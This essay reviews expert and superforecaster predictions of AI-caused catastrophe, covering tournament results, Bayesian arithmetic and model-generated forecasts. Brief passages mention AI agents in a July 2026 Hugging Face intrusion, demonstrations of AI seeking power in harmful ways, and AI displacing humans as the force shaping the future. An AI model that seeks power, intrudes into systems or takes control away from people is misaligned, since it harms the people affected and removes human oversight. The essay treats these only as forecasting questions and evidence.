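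That seems very little for a finding so alarming. The reason is that the sceptics thought it very unlikely. According to Karger, they gave it about a 1% chance, and would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. If *p* is their estimate should it not happen, the two possibilities have to average out to what they believe now:

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × *p* = 0.1%

so *p* is about 0.09%. A sceptic therefore expects, with 99% confidence, to reach 2030 with almost exactly the same view. The concerned group would become less worried if nobody had found such abilities by then, because several years would have passed without them.

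Rosenberg and colleagues point out that probably no question could close most of the gap, because if both sides could name one and roughly agreed on its likely answer, they would already disagree less. The institute tried another way of finding informative questions in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), which asked experts to build simplified networks of linked questions about AI risk, where the answer to one changes the probability of the next.

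The two groups also differed in what evidence would change their estimates. The most useful questions for the concerned group were mostly about alignment research, although a war between major powers would have changed its estimates too. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Progress in many AI abilities and the technology's much-debated near-term economic effects mattered little to either group's estimates.

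For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether their peers would change their minds. The researchers think this is most likely because people expect trusted colleagues to change their minds only for good evidence, but they can't rule out simple deference. If deference matters, a group could hold its view for years and then shift all at once.

The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 is closer to what the sceptics asked for than anything they had seen in 2023, but the agents did not show the full combination of abilities in the METR question. Asking the same 22 people the original questions again would show whether an incident like this changes sceptics' views as much as they predicted.

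### What the groups agreed about

Both groups thought AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with the sceptics giving this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. They disagreed far more about what would follow. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

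The concerned group and the sceptics came closest to agreeing on a broader question about the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, that at least one of three outcomes would occur: extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population, or a fall in average self-reported well-being to below 4 out of 10.

Karger interprets this as a disagreement largely about timing, since the sceptics spread their risk more evenly over the thousand years. Timing alone can't reconcile the sceptics' answers, though. If a 30% risk is spread evenly over a thousand years, the part that falls before 2100 is

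1 − 0.7^(77/1000) ≈ 2.7%

which is more than twenty times their 0.12%. They may have expected the risk to be much lower this century than later. They may also have had milder outcomes in mind, because widespread misery counts in the long-range question but is not an existential catastrophe. Both are probably true, and the second means that part of the agreement comes from asking about a less extreme event.

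The later date for human displacement suggests that the pace of AI matters more than the comparison of slow and rapid progress up to 2030 could show. A person can expect human-level AI this century and still think it will take centuries to gain the physical means, or people's permission, to run the world. Some sceptics expected a long tail of tasks to keep requiring humans.

### Starting points and the burden of proof

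The researchers trace much of the remaining disagreement to assumptions that have little to do with AI. The sceptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of humanity unlikely. The concerned group started from the example of humans, a more intelligent species, wiping out large mammals on most continents. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted were much use for forecasting.

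The tournament offers some support for this account, because people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons. They may think that civilisation is fragile.

People who start with very different probabilities can still disagree after seeing a good deal of the same evidence. In Bayesian reasoning, a person updates the odds of an event by multiplying them by a ratio, which is the probability of the new evidence if the event is coming divided by its probability if it is not. A sceptic who starts at 0.12% would need evidence with a ratio of about 200 to reach a concerned person's 20%. If both instead see weaker evidence, with a ratio of 5, and agree on how to interpret it, the sceptic moves from 0.12% to 0.6% and the concerned person from 20% to 56%. Although both multiply their odds by the same ratio, the gap between their probabilities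 grows from 20 percentage points to 55.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that people who expect a break with history favour long arguments because they have the burden of proof. A sceptic can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while they have to explain why it would, which takes several steps. Another reader replied that this doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable, and that it is a bad sign when such an argument fails to persuade people with a good predictive record.

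The concerned group saw the burden differently. According to a third commenter, the first point in the group's summary of its own position was that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. On that view, it is the optimist whose forecast depends on many steps, each of which could fail. The commenter added that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left this point out, so even here the two sides may not have fully understood each other.

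### How the first predictions turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate on questions in the experts' own field. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse.

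On AI, both groups expected too little. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

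The experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of

(21.4 ÷ 9.3) × (25 ÷ 7.2) × (43.5 ÷ 20.1) × (8.6 ÷ 2.3) ≈ 65

But the four are far from independent. Someone who underestimated language models in general would have missed all of them for the same reason, so together they may provide little more evidence than a single result would.

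The experts also expected rapid change where it didn't happen. They thought machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, while the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups were also too optimistic about the price of green hydrogen, the experts more so. Forecasters who expected fast technological change in general would have done better on AI but worse on climate technology.

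Individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat two very simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the existing trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen. The median of many people's forecasts did much better than individual forecasts, but it still did not clearly beat the trend-based method.

### Who underestimated AI after that?

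In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a writer on AI and a member of LEAP's panel, compares later forecasts with events. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months the most, that experts did better but still underestimated it, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He thinks that what the leaders said would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen.

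Todd's most striking example is from AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, in which the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics. OpenAI announced a solution to one such problem in September 2026, although mathematicians have not yet formally validated it. Todd's own forecasts were also often too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. By September 2026 it had scored 94%.

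The 2025 accuracy check supports his ranking of experts above superforecasters on AI progress. Some of his details are less reliable. He puts the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at 53% by the end of 2025, but another published figure is 33%. His own forecast of 23% for the end of 2026 was too low by either figure. He also says that AI reached a three-hour time horizon at 80% success in April 2026, but METR added that result in May. This difference doesn't affect his argument.

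The claim about company leaders needs more caution. It is too early to check most of their boldest predictions, such as human-level AI by 2029 or unemployment of 10–20% within five years. Todd also picked the comparisons himself, and nearly all of them measure the same thing, the speed of AI progress. The cautious majority of forecasters did well at predicting the effects of that progress. They expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none.

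The blog Astral Codex Ten, which discussed the repeated underestimates with staff at the institute, gives two possible interpretations. One is that forecasters made one mistake about one trend, and may do no worse than usual in future. The other is that good forecasters' usual method, starting from historical frequencies and adjusting slightly, works badly for AI. The second interpretation would also weaken the sceptics' case about risk, because their low estimates rely on the same method. It is unclear by how much, since that method would have improved the climate forecasts.

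### Why a good record on benchmarks isn't a record on disasters

In the tournament data, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions barely correlated with their forecasts of long-term risk. The most accurate quarter were not clearly more or less worried than the rest. With only 38 questions, each person's score is a noisy measure of skill, and that noise could hide a real correlation. Nobody can yet use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts are more reliable.

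Waiting for a catastrophe is not much of a test either. Of the tournament's two groups, the superforecasters gave a 99.99% chance that AI would not kill a tenth of humanity by 2030 and the AI experts gave 99.65%. If 2031 arrives without such a disaster, the result will favour the superforecasters by a factor of 1.003. Even if the whole century passes safely, the factor will be only

97.87 ÷ 88 ≈ 1.11

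which is weaker evidence than any one of the four AI results above. A catastrophe would be much more informative, but nobody wants to settle the question that way.

Smaller harms happen more often and would make better tests of forecasters. However, the resolved questions on AI covered benchmarks and other signs of progress, so a perfect score on them would not show that a forecaster can predict whether an ability will lead to a disaster. Even AI's early success on the virologists' troubleshooting test did not raise the median forecast of an epidemic in the next survey.

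Superforecasters who now accept that they were wrong about the pace of AI could still think extinction is less likely than the AI experts do. In the survey after the tournament, assuming AGI by 2070 raised the superforecasters' median probability of extinction to 1%, which is still below the 2% that the AI experts gave without that assumption.

More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Most of the questions from the adversarial collaboration also resolve that year.

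### Forecasts made by AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing AI models' forecasts of catastrophe on a dashboard called the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes the method. The first version used four of the most capable models available: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The headline figure is the median of the four models' forecasts. The process runs every week, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

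| AI kills more than 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| LEAP's experts, May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Tournament's AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Tournament's superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The models gave only a 0.01% chance of such a catastrophe within twelve months. To reach 0.47% by the end of 2030, the risk after those twelve months would have to average about 0.14% a year, some fourteen times as high. The models' forecasts for 2050 also differed, with Claude Opus 5 giving 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra 7.5%.

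The institute also asks how the forecasts change if AI improves faster than expected. Each model predicted what the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI abilities, would be in six months. For a score at the 75th percentile of the models' own predictions, their forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take the median from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

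AI has become good at ordinary forecasting, which is the case for taking these numbers seriously. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test. But ForecastBench can only use questions that resolve soon, and most of AIRO's questions take longer.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute tested AI models on conditional forecasts about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Staff expected gradual improvement, but thought the models were still behind the best superforecasters. Questions about what a policy would cause are harder still, because governments often act when they already see danger. The institute is studying this with a computer strategy game that researchers can replay from the same point with one thing changed.

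AI models, like people, have underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave about a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the famous open problems in mathematics that year. Asking a model to adopt the outlook of people who expect very fast progress doesn't help much. Institute staff said the model then raises its estimates for everything to do with AI, without working out what would follow.

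AI models have no track record on forecasts for 2050 or 2100. Their agreement with human experts is also weak support for their forecasts, because a model that searches the web for the risk of an AI catastrophe can find the experts' published estimates. All four models come from two companies, so they may share errors that taking a median will not remove.

### Have views on harm converged since 2022?

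No study shows that experts as a whole have moved closer together on how much harm AI will do. The experts' medians for 2100 in the previous table, 12% in 2022 and 5% in 2026, come from different groups of people, so the fall much of the way towards the superforecasters' 2.13% doesn't show that the disagreement has narrowed. The 2022 figure comes from about thirty AI specialists, in a tournament where 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup. LEAP's much larger panel, which produced the 2026 figure, includes many economists and people from industry. To test whether views have converged, researchers would need to ask the 2022 experts and superforecasters the same questions again.

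LEAP's experts and superforecasters give similar answers about whether a much smaller AI-driven disaster will happen by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked that question in 2026, so nobody knows whether the two groups agreed less before then.

Other surveys still find wide disagreement about catastrophe, including AI Impacts' latest one and the Delphi study, despite its three rounds.

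Experts and superforecasters now seem closer on how fast AI will advance. In LEAP, their forecast dates for AGI are only three years apart, whereas in 2022 the experts gave a probability nine times as high as the superforecasters did that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The questions and the participants differ here too, so this is only a hint of convergence.

Disagreement about harm has narrowed most clearly over biological attacks, where the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' study moved closer together after the laboratory trial. But they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts at the same time, so the study can't show which of the two brought them closer.
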